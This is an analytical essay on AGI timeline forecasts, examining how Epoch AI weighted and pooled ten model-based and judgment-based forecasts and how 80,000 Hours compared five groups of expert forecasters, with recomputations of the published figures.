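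The insights-based model also assumes that AI needs a number of discoveries, but it uses a count of past ones. The count includes discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a type of neural network that can retain information over long sequences. It shows a roughly constant pace since 1945, which the model projects forward. The model also needs a distribution for the share of the necessary discoveries that researchers have already made. The default is a Pareto distribution, whose long tail leaves a real chance that AI needs many times more discoveries than researchers have made so far, so the median is later than the year 3000.

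The constant pace is the weakest assumption. Later discoveries will take longer if researchers have already made the easy ones, but they will come faster if many more people work on AI. The model also makes a more basic assumption, that progress comes from insights that improve performance without using more resources. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a model of the same kind, states this openly. Cotra's model mostly emphasizes resources, so it is not surprising that the two results are so far apart.

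The phase transitions model is based on the economist Robin Hanson's work on rare shifts to a much more productive kind of economy, such as the Industrial Revolution. Hanson counted how many times the economy doubled in size between one shift and the next. The model uses these counts to produce a distribution for the number of doublings before the next shift. A Pareto distribution gives far longer waits than an exponential one, and there are too few past shifts to tell which is right. Forecasting a date for AI also requires an estimate of how likely AI is to cause the next shift or soon follow from it. That estimate needs an inside view, so the model isn't purely an outside-view one.

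Epoch AI's table lists a 10% probability by 2042 for this model, but only 8% by 2050. A cumulative probability cannot fall over time, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

### Five judgments

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Epoch AI asked the team for a new estimate, and eight members submitted figures after meeting on 21 January 2023. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) defines the forecast event as the development of a system that could pass a Turing test in which judges try to identify the machine, as in the Metaculus question. The system would compete against people who are more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. To pass, it would have to convince at least half of the judges that it was more human than at least a third of those people.

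One reader objected that judges could go on spotting an AI by small quirks long after it had transformed the economy, or that an AI could pass the test but have little economic effect because of its cost or regulation. Misha Yagudin replied that the forecasters had instructions to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its letter. This avoids edge cases but makes it less clear what event the eight people were forecasting.

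Six of the eight forecasters gave a median between 2034 and 2039, and the other two gave 2050 and 2060. The average was 2041. Epoch AI's table has 2043 because Atkinson fitted a curve to each person's answers before combining them. Fitting the curves also raised the probability of AGI by 2100 from 81% to 89%, even though two of the forecasters thought there was at least a 10% chance that a catastrophe would prevent AGI from ever arriving.

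The team's previous published estimate was a 32% chance within 20 years, and its new average was 31% by 2030. Yagudin and colleagues attribute the change to spending more time on the question, experience with the latest AI systems, and a shift from approaches like Davidson's towards thinking through how AI progress might go year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan. They also note that members interested in AI may have been more likely to take part, and that the team's good record comes mostly from questions that resolve within 12 months. That record is some evidence of general forecasting skill, but nobody has tested that skill on a question like this one.

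The Metaculus figure is the community forecast on 11 October 2022, when 314 people had contributed. Samotsvety's members met more than three months later, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. By March 2023, the Metaculus forecast date was only about ten years away, according to the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

Epoch AI reports that the 2022 AI Impacts survey had 738 respondents, a 17% response rate, and warns that people who expect AI soon may have been more willing to answer. The choice of question probably matters more than this possible bias. The median of 2059 is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while the same survey's date for full automation of labor, recorded by Sarma and colleagues, was 2164. That later date would have placed the survey with the outside-view models. Adamczewski finds evidence that the HLMI dates from these surveys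 have been reported far more widely than the full-automation dates, and Epoch AI's table is another example.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. Her dates moved earlier partly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and because AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She had also come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, so she shifted weight in her model towards a less demanding anchor. Epoch AI lists this forecast among the judgment-based forecasts, but notes that she derived it from her biological anchors model, so readers who reject that model have little reason to accept the forecast.

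A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that, under its forecast, if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, it has a 23% chance of arriving in the next four years (15 of the remaining 65 percentage points). If it has not arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the whole of the following decade. The reader thought this drop too steep, though a slowdown in the growth of computation could explain some of it. Cotra gave no figure for 2100 in this set, and the 97% in Epoch AI's table comes from the fitted curve. Her original model gave 78%.

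Karnofsky was forecasting AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Epoch AI fitted its curve to his probabilities for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036, which produced a 24% chance by 2030. He never gave that number, and it fits poorly with his estimate of over 10% by 2036. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls biological anchors the forecast he finds most informative, so his judgment isn't independent of that model either.

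### Judgments earliest, outside-view models latest

Epoch AI reports that the outside-view models gave the latest dates, the inside-view models gave earlier ones, and the judgment-based forecasts tended to be earlier still. The outside-view models give late dates because their long tails put much of the probability centuries away. Epoch AI interprets these tails as futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Inside-view models project the growth of inputs that people already understand, so they leave less room for such delays.

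Epoch AI's explanation for the early judgments is more tentative. The judges may give the models little or no weight, or accept the reasoning but prefer different inputs, and it's not possible to tell which from the forecasts alone. Epoch AI thinks most of them were probably taking an inside view based on recent progress in machine learning.

The judgments are clearly higher than the models for 2030, when every judgment is at least 12% and every model is at most 8%. For 2050, however, the biological anchors model has a higher probability (47%) than both the AI Impacts survey and Karnofsky, and its median is seven or eight years earlier than theirs. By 2100, the inside-view models and the judgments overlap almost completely, while no outside-view model exceeds 21%. Only the outside-view models are consistently much lower than the other forecasts.

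The middle group is also very small. Only two of the models take an inside view, and one of them is about brain emulation, so in practice the group is Cotra's model from 2020. All the judgments except Karnofsky's date from 2022 or January 2023, so part of the gap between models and judgments could be due to two years of news. Cotra's median moved by ten years in that time, roughly the gap between her original model and the earliest judgments.

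### Changes to the main inputs since 2023

The growth rates in Cotra's biological anchors model were much too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, concludes that she forecast spending and hardware prices fairly well but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, and had assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this than on any of the model's other three main components. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months.

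Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, in the same month as Epoch AI's review. He added a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do part of the research speed up the rest. He estimated that going from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI would take 10,000 times more effective computation. This feedback makes the model's forecast dates earlier, and with his settings it gave a date of about 2040 for AI able to automate the whole economy.

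John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) put newer data into Davidson's model. Effective computation had been growing about 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold. At that rate, it grows 100,000-fold, the difference between Cotra's short and long horizons, in less than five years instead of 13. Faster growth alone moved the forecast date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and the two changes together moved the date to late 2028. His average across a wider range of scenarios was 2030. The growth rate is based on measurements, but the 2.5% figure is largely a guess, which Crox says is hard to ground in evidence.

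Alexander argues that the anchors have mattered little, since removing all except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the original result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating how much computation AGI needs is the hard part of the problem, and that Kokotajlo improved the framework by replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates.

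Kokotajlo's forecast would now probably meet Epoch AI's inclusion rule. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which he helped to build, uses METR's measurements of the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, instead of comparisons with the brain. Its first milestone is the full automation of coding at an AI company, which comes before AGI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

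## How did Epoch AI turn ten forecasts into two pooled estimates?

Epoch AI's review also combines the ten forecasts into two curves, one for the five models and one for the five judgments.

| Pooled forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Five judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

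Epoch AI asked staff members how much they trusted each forecast, fitted a smooth curve to each one, and pooled the curves, giving more weight to the forecasts the staff trusted more. It used one formula for the model-based forecasts and another for the judgment-based ones. The review shows enough of the working for readers to redo most of it by hand.

### How eight people weighted the forecasts

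Eight Epoch AI staff members scored each forecast. For a model, the score was the probability they gave that its assumptions and method were essentially accurate. For a judgment, it was the probability they gave that the forecaster was well calibrated on this subject, meaning that things the forecaster calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Epoch AI scaled each person's scores to add up to 1 within each group, then averaged the eight sets of scores.

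| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Cotra's personal update | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
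| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 |

The scaled weights don't show how much anyone trusted the models as a group. Someone who gave three models a 30%, 15% and 5% chance of being right, and the other two no chance, would end up with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Someone who gave the same three 60%, 30% and 10% would get the same weights, even though the first person thinks it quite likely that all five models are wrong. Epoch AI asks readers to treat the weights as a rough guide to how trustworthy the models are relative to each other, not as exact probabilities, and adds that the weights don't necessarily reflect what its staff believe about AGI timelines overall.

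Epoch's comments explain some of the weights. Whole brain emulation scored low because current progress in AI has little to do with copying brains, and because the model relied on projections of computing power that had not come true. Samotsvety and Metaculus scored well because most of the eight staff members knew both and trusted their forecasting. The staff disagreed more about the AI Impacts survey, partly over its method.

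Epoch AI also says the team was split between people who weighted inside and outside views equally and people who preferred inside views. The individual weights varied more than that, with one respondent putting 79% on the three outside-view models and two others putting 56% and 59% on them.

Trust in a forecaster's record is a sensible basis for a weight if the record covers similar questions. Metaculus's record only partly does, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the site's accuracy on long-term AI questions is unclear. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a reader who cited Epoch AI's weight of 0.23 in defence of Metaculus also listed the site's Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. A year before resolution, the community forecast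 had scored 0.145 across all subjects but 0.254 on AI questions, no better than always answering 50%. The AI score is weak evidence because it covers only 13 questions, but it is a reason to apply some discount to the site's general record when judging its AI forecasts.

Two of the average weights don't match the individual weights. The mean of the eight weights for biological anchors is 0.52, not 0.50, and the mean for phase transitions is 0.14, not 0.16. Rounding cannot explain differences this large, since it changes each individual weight by at most 0.005. Correcting the averages would have little effect on the results, raising the pooled probability for 2050 by less than one percentage point.

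### How Epoch AI fitted the curves

The ten sources gave probabilities for different years, and some gave only two or three. Epoch AI needed a complete curve for each source to pool them at any date, so it fitted a gamma distribution to each source's points, as AI Impacts had done in its 2022 survey.

Adamczewski explains that a gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points on a forecaster's curve exactly, but generally not three. To fit three points, AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. Adamczewski found that this method sometimes matches two of a respondent's points closely but badly misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point.

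The early end of a combined curve can differ from the individual forecasts. Atkinson's combined curve for Samotsvety reaches 10% in 2024, but the eight forecasters' own 10% dates, listed in the update by Yagudin and colleagues, all fall between 2025 and 2028.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves in the 2023 AI Impacts survey with more flexible ones that pass through every point, and the overall result hardly changed. That survey had well over a thousand sets of answers about human-level AI, and most of the fits were acceptable. But Epoch AI pooled five curves at a time and gave one of the models half the weight, so a poor fit to that model would noticeably affect the result.

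### Why it used two formulas

For the models, Epoch AI took a weighted linear average. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the five models' probabilities for a given year and *w*₁ to *w*₅ are their weights, the pooled probability is

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄ + *w*₅*p*₅

The justification comes from the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose that exactly one of five sets of assumptions is true, but nobody knows which. Multiplying the chance that each set is true by the chance of AGI by 2050 if it is, then adding the five products, gives the overall chance of AGI by 2050. Epoch AI uses each model's weight as a stand-in for the chance that its assumptions hold.

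For the judgments, Epoch AI used a weighted geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 60% chance has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The formula raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight and multiplies the results:

*O* = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)]^*w*₁ × [*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)]^*w*₂ × … × [*p*₅/(1 − *p*₅)]^*w*₅

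The pooled probability is then *O*/(1 + *O*).

Epoch AI made the change because each judgment is somebody's final opinion after taking everything into account, not one of several rival hypotheses, and all the judgments might hold useful information. It considers the geometric mean of odds to be best practice in forecasting for pooling such opinions. One advantage is that if all the forecasters revise their odds by the same factor after a piece of news, the pooled odds change by that factor too, which isn't true of a linear average.

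The two formulas differ most when a forecast is near 0% or 100%. Adamczewski compares two forecasts of 1% and 10% with two of 0.1% and 10%. The linear average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This greater sensitivity helps if the person who said 0.1% had good evidence, but hurts if that person was overconfident. The geometric mean of odds was unusable for the AI Impacts survey because, for nearly any year, many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such value can force the result to 0% or 100%.

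### Recomputing the pooled figures

With the published weights and each model's probability for 2050, the linear average is

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8% = 28.9%

The models are in the order biological anchors, semi-informative priors, insights, whole brain emulation and phase transitions. Epoch AI reports 27%. For the judgments, the probabilities are 40% (AI Impacts), 63% (Metaculus), 60% (Samotsvety), 60% (Cotra) and 44% (Karnofsky), and the pooled odds are

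0.67^0.08 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.40 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 = 1.34

Odds of 1.34 are a probability of 57%, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

Epoch AI's pooled figures for the models don't match the table's weighted averages for the other two years either. Epoch AI gives 8% for 2030 and 54% for 2100, while the weighted averages are 6.3% and 51%. Only its 2050 figure is lower than the weighted average.

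The fitted curves can account for this pattern. Epoch AI pooled the curves, but its table gives each source's own probabilities where available. Biological anchors, which has half the weight, is listed at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and no gamma curve passes through all three points. One that starts in 2023 and matches the first two is above 90% by 2100. The gamma curve with the smallest squared errors gives roughly 12%, 42% and 81%, which is too high for 2030 and 2100 and too low for 2050. Using those numbers for biological anchors and keeping the other four models unchanged gives weighted averages of about 8%, 26% and 53%, close to the published 8%, 27% and 54%. The exact fit depends on the starting year and the points used, but it produces gaps in the same direction and of about the same size as those in the table.

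The judgment-based forecasts are less affected because they are closer together. For these, the odds formula gives 24% for 2030, compared with the published 25%, and 88% for 2100, the same as the published figure.

One of the inputs also changed after the review came out. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) was first published on 17 January, four days before Samotsvety's forecasters met. Epoch AI then replaced Samotsvety's older forecast, which had much later dates, with the new one. This raised Samotsvety's probability of AGI by 2100 from 73% to 89%. Because Samotsvety's forecast has a weight of 0.40, using the older figure would lower the pooled judgment for 2100 from 88% to about 82%.

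### Do the weights or the formula matter more?

Epoch AI warns that the pooled models are sensitive to the weights, "and even more so to choice of aggregation methodology", and its table has enough detail for readers to test this.

With the average weights, the linear formula gives a 29% probability by 2050. Using each staff respondent's own weights instead gives probabilities from 16% to 41%, a change of up to 13 points, though four of the eight results fall between 25% and 28%. The 16% comes from the respondent who put 79% of the weight on outside-view models, and the 41% from one who put 83% on biological anchors. Keeping the average weights but switching to the odds formula lowers the estimate by five points, to 24%.

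The median date also depends more on the weights than on the formula. Both formulas give a 51% probability by 2100, so the median falls near the end of the century with either. The weights of the respondent who favoured biological anchors raise that probability to 69%, which puts the median decades earlier. The weights of the respondent who favoured outside views lower it to 33%, which puts the median well into the next century or later.

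Epoch AI's remark holds at the late end of the curve. The pooled models don't reach 90% until 3022 because the outside-view models have almost half of the weight, and a linear average can't reach 90% while they remain low. In the odds formula, one model with a probability near 100% can outweigh several with much lower probabilities. By 2300, the gamma curve for biological anchors described above is at about 99.8%. If the other four models stayed at their 2100 values, the linear average would then be 62% and the odds formula would give 93%. Those four can only rise after 2100, so the odds formula would reach 90% more than seven centuries earlier than the linear average does.

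The 99.8% is a product of the fitting, so it isn't a reason to prefer the odds formula. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that all six of her anchors were much too low, but a gamma curve always approaches 100%. If the figure for biological anchors in 2300 were 90% instead of 99.8%, the odds formula would give 62% and the linear average 57%. That ten-point change, in an input nobody can check, would lower the odds formula's result by about 30 points.

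A compiler could also have used formulas other than these two. Adamczewski combined survey answers with the median, and a weighted median would take the probability of the model at the midpoint of the total weight. Biological anchors has exactly half of the weight in Epoch AI's published averages, so the weighted median for 2050 could be anything between 25% and 47%. With the mean of the eight individual weights, it is 47%, which is higher than any respondent's linear average. Averaging the models' median dates would be worse, because the insights-based model has a median later than the year 3000. Even with a weight of only 0.03, it would make the pooled date at least 28 years later than if it had the same median as biological anchors. If "methodology" includes options like these, Epoch AI's remark is fair for 2050 and for the median too.

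The pooled estimate from the judgment-based forecasts is much more robust. Its probability by 2050 stays between 54% and 59% whichever respondent's weights are used. A linear average would also give 57% by 2050, with 24% by 2030 and 85% by 2100, so using a different formula for judgments made very little difference. The 44-year gap between the two pooled medians comes from the forecasts themselves.

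Readers who disagree with the staff can enter their own weights in a calculator on the review's web page.

### Are the models really alternatives?

The linear formula assumes that if one model is right, the others are wrong. When Sevilla presented *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that brain emulation does not fit this assumption. It is a separate route to the same result, so someone could expect both machine learning and brain emulation to succeed, each at a different, uncertain date. AI would then arrive by whichever route is faster.

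The arithmetic is different for separate routes to AGI. If biological anchors gives a 47% chance by 2050, brain emulation gives 25%, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%. Any weighted average of the two is between 25% and 47%. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view models, already allow for brain emulation implicitly. That is a good answer for Davidson's model, which doesn't depend on how researchers build AGI, but not for biological anchors, which is about training a system and has half of the weight. The 60% is only an illustration, because cheap computing would probably help both routes, which makes independence too strong an assumption.

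Another reason semi-informative priors fit the formula poorly is that Davidson meant his result as a starting point, which a person can accept and then revise in light of Cotra's. Assigning each result a probability of being "right", and making those probabilities add up to 1, treats the two as mutually exclusive.

Biological anchors, the model with the largest weight, is itself a mixture of six sets of assumptions. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* summarises David Roodman's April 2020 review of Cotra's draft. His main criticism was that the draft gives weight to several frameworks that contradict one another, given the parameters it favours. This makes Epoch AI's question hard to answer, though it is no objection to Cotra's arithmetic, since a linear average is meant to combine contradictory frameworks. A respondent asked whether the assumptions of biological anchors were accurate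 had to decide which of the six sets to judge, or else judge the method of spreading weight across them.

### Forecasters who influence one another

Another reader of Sevilla's post wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts are, and assumed that the Metaculus forecast already took account of the models. Sevilla thanked her but didn't correct her. Epoch AI deals with part of the problem by separating models from judgments, but the judgments can still influence one another. Cotra and Karnofsky were colleagues who discussed these questions, and both of their forecasts rely on biological anchors. Together, the two forecasts have 29% of the weight.

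Removing both of them and scaling up the other three weights changes the pooled judgment for 2050 only from 57% to 59%. The overlap matters more for how much confidence to place in the forecasters' agreement. Similar dates from five forecasters would be good evidence that the dates are reasonable if the five had worked separately, but weaker evidence if they had read the same reports and talked to one another, and the pooled figure would be the same in both cases.

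The people who set the weights were also close to the forecasters. Yagudin and colleagues say they made their forecast at the request of "our colleagues at Epoch", who gave it the largest weight of the five judgments. Epoch AI also found that staff who trusted biological anchors tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast. The correlation between the two sets of weights is about 0.6, but it falls to about 0.3 without the one respondent who gave both the highest weight. People give more trust to work that they know and whose reasoning resembles their own, and eight people from one research group are likely to know much the same work, so none of this suggests favouritism.

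Some readers took the forecasters' influence on one another as a reason to give more weight to outside-view models. With all the weight on the three outside-view models, in their existing proportions, the linear average is 10% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. But this would not remove the problem of mutual influence, because most of that weight would go to Davidson's report, which came from Open Philanthropy, as Cotra's did.

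Financial markets might have supplied a more independent forecast. Investors who expected transformative AI soon would also expect fast growth, which should raise long-term interest rates. When a reader asked why the review had no such estimate, Sevilla answered that getting a full set of probabilities from interest rates requires assumptions about, for example, economic growth after transformative AI, and that as far as he knew nobody had done it. He later added that it was possible in principle, given an assumed growth rate and chance of catastrophe.

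### What event do the pooled dates refer to?

Epoch AI labels the columns of its table "TAI/AGI" and warns that the sources forecast slightly different things, so readers should take the pooled figures with "an extra pinch of salt". The 2045 median mostly reflects forecasts of when AI will pass certain tests, because Metaculus and Samotsvety together carry 63% of the weight. Both forecast a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, and Metaculus added three other tests. Cotra and Karnofsky forecast a transformation of the economy or of science, and the AI Impacts survey has only 8% of the weight.

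One commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* pointed out that nothing in Metaculus's definitions is transformative in itself. Another, responding to Samotsvety's update, suggested forecasting something measurable, such as the first year when world energy consumption exceeds 130% of every earlier year's. A shared target like this would make pooling much easier to justify, but the sources would have had to adopt it before making their forecasts, and Epoch AI could only collect what they had already published.

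The models have the same problem. Cotra's model, which has half of the weight, forecasts transformative AI. The 2089 estimate is therefore mainly about economic transformation, while the 2045 estimate is mainly about a Turing test, and some of the 44-year gap may reflect this difference.

A reader of Sevilla's post noted that the midpoint of the two medians is 2067 and asked how much weight each kind of forecast should get. Nobody answered the question there, but Epoch AI views models as priors and judgments as posteriors, which implies that readers shouldn't average the two medians. Someone who trusts the forecasters can use the pooled judgments, and someone who doesn't can start from the models and revise them.

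## What did 80,000 Hours conclude from comparing five groups of experts?

80,000 Hours compared five groups of forecasters and summed up their views in a sentence, whereas Epoch AI pooled its forecasts with a formula. Benjamin Todd wrote the review, which came out on 21 March 2025 as *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* and is now titled *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

Todd wrote the review for non-experts, and he begins by warning them that no experts can tell them when AGI will arrive, because every group has weaknesses. The review supports a longer article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, which argues from trends in AI itself. Todd says he mostly prefers that kind of reasoning.

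This table gives his dates and shortens his comments:

| Group | 25% chance of AGI by | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders (January 2025) | 2026 | Know most about the next systems; most accurate recently | Selected for optimism; gain from hype; not forecasters; too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | about 2032 | Understand the technology; less selected | Not forecasters; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
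| Metaculus forecasters (January 2025) | 2027 | Good at near-term forecasts; interested in AI | Probably selected for that interest; skill may not carry over to AGI |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 2047 | Good at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI; some forecasts already wrong; answered before the 2023 boom |
| Samotsvety (2023) | about 2029 | Excellent record; know more about AI | Selected for thinking AI important; skill may not carry over to AGI |

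### Why the table uses a 25% chance

Todd doesn't explain why he chose 25%, but it suits his question of whether AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, because most people would take seriously a one-in-four chance of something so important.

The choice also makes the dates in the table look much earlier than medians would. Three of the five dates fall before 2030, and a fourth comes soon after. The company leaders gave no probabilities, but the other four groups have 50% dates of 2031 (Metaculus), 2041 (Samotsvety's own average), 2047 (the researchers) and 2060 (the superforecasters).

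A 25% date can also move quickly. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, it was July 2027 when 1,437 people had forecast and October 2026 when 1,499 had. A table made from the later snapshot would have listed 2026 instead of 2027.

For the company leaders, "two to five years" from January 2025 means 2027 to 2030, so Todd's 25% date of 2026 is a year before the range begins. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic is the only AI company known to have an official forecast. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. An expected date is usually closer to a median than to a 25% date, so Todd's date may be too late for Anthropic, though it is probably too early for a leader who meant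 five years.

### How Todd judges the company leaders and the researchers

Todd gives the company leaders some weight because they see new systems first, even though they have money to raise and were always likely to be optimistic about AI. He guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years.

Some readers of *The case for AGI by 2030* thought this was too generous. One pointed out that nobody relies on tobacco executives to say whether tobacco is safe. Todd answered that the leaders were forecasting capabilities, not harm, and that someone might reasonably ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. He added that he wouldn't defer to the leaders and that his argument didn't depend on them.

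He is also sceptical of the researchers' numbers. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do this, they changed the date to 2025. They also gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, although the combined forecast in the 2023 survey was a chance of about 25% that machines could do every task by then.

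The second point is stronger. The Python dates are medians, and a forecaster whose median is 2025 may also think there is a substantial chance of 2023, so one early arrival doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Many early arrivals would be better evidence of bias, and the median date for high-level machine intelligence did move 13 years earlier between the two surveys.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

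The superforecasters' date comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, discussing their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

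The organisers asked about AGI in several ways. They asked when "advanced AI", a system that passes four tests, would arrive, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. In a survey after the tournament, they asked about AI that could cheaply replace all human labor, or transform the world to a similar degree.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
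|---|---|---|
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AI that can replace all human labor, or the equivalent, by 2070 | 13% | 20% |

Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the Bostrom question. Between 26 and 34 superforecasters answered each tournament question, and 78 answered the later survey.

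Todd used the XPT's advanced AI question, on which the superforecasters gave a 5% chance by 2035 and a 95% chance by 2120. His table gives their 25% date as 2047, but his text gives 2048. The XPT definition differs from the one in the Metaculus general AI question, although Todd says they are the same. Three of the four tests are similar, but the fourth is learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in the XPT and assembling a model car on Metaculus. Hadshar rates the XPT version as easier. The superforecasters therefore gave a later date for an easier achievement, so they disagree with Metaculus more than the table suggests. The table also lists Samotsvety under the same definition, although Yagudin and colleagues used only a Turing test.

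The superforecasters' date would have been much later if Todd had picked either of the other two questions. They reached 25% a little after 2050 on the Bostrom question. They gave only 13% by 2070 on the question about replacing human labor, so their 25% date must be later still. One reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* gave 2081 as the superforecasters' median, 21 years later than their median for advanced AI. Todd's choice is reasonable, though, because the advanced AI question is the closest to the one on Metaculus.

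### Is Todd right to discount the superforecasters?

Todd gives four reasons for putting little weight on the XPT forecasts. The superforecasters made them before ChatGPT, they didn't know much about AI, their forecasts of growth in training computation had already proved wrong, and their track record came from near-term political questions. In the comments on his longer article, he calls the result "pretty weak evidence".

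The claim that they underestimated AI has good support. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four concerned AI results, three of them benchmark scores and the fourth a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

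The superforecasters' bad record on benchmarks is a reason to trust their AGI dates less, but it doesn't show which other group's dates to use. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly found, in another survey, that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later.

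Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed the views of the experts or the superforecasters, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because any embarrassment over the outcome was so distant. Sarma and colleagues take the lasting disagreement as a sign that short-term forecasting skill may not carry over to AGI. The disagreement alone can't show this, because one side might have been right, but discussion with experts didn't make the superforecasters' dates much earlier.

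Some forecasts made since ChatGPT's release still put AGI decades away, which weakens Todd's point about it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in the spring of 2026, and *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives their median forecast for AGI as 2050. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the definition required AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. These experts were also a different group from the 2022 superforecasters. Still, their answers show that people who know about ChatGPT and its successors can expect AGI, on a strict definition, only around the middle of the century.

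### Weighing the groups without a formula

Todd puts "some weight on all the groups" and concludes that, overall, experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, while many expect it much later. He doesn't specify how much weight each group gets, so readers can't recompute his result as they can Epoch AI's.

Readers can still check how much the weights would matter. Drawing a straight line between the known points on each curve gives roughly a 44% chance of AGI by 2030 for Metaculus and 19% for the researchers. Samotsvety's figure is 28%, and the superforecasters' is below 5%. Equal weights give an average of about 23%, but other weights could give anything from below 5% (superforecasters only) to 44% (Metaculus only). Todd's phrase "a realistic possibility" is vague enough to describe most of that range, so his conclusion holds under almost any choice of weights.

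Todd also says that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable, so they neither rule out AGI before 2030 nor establish that it will happen. This is a sensible reply to anyone who says real experts all reject the idea. But the forecasts can support his view that AGI before 2030 is realistic only if they deserve at least some trust. He leaves most of the positive case for that view to his longer article.

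He argues that disagreement among experts doesn't justify inaction. In his analogy, if 30% of experts say that an airplane will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus isn't a good reason for a passenger to ignore the danger.

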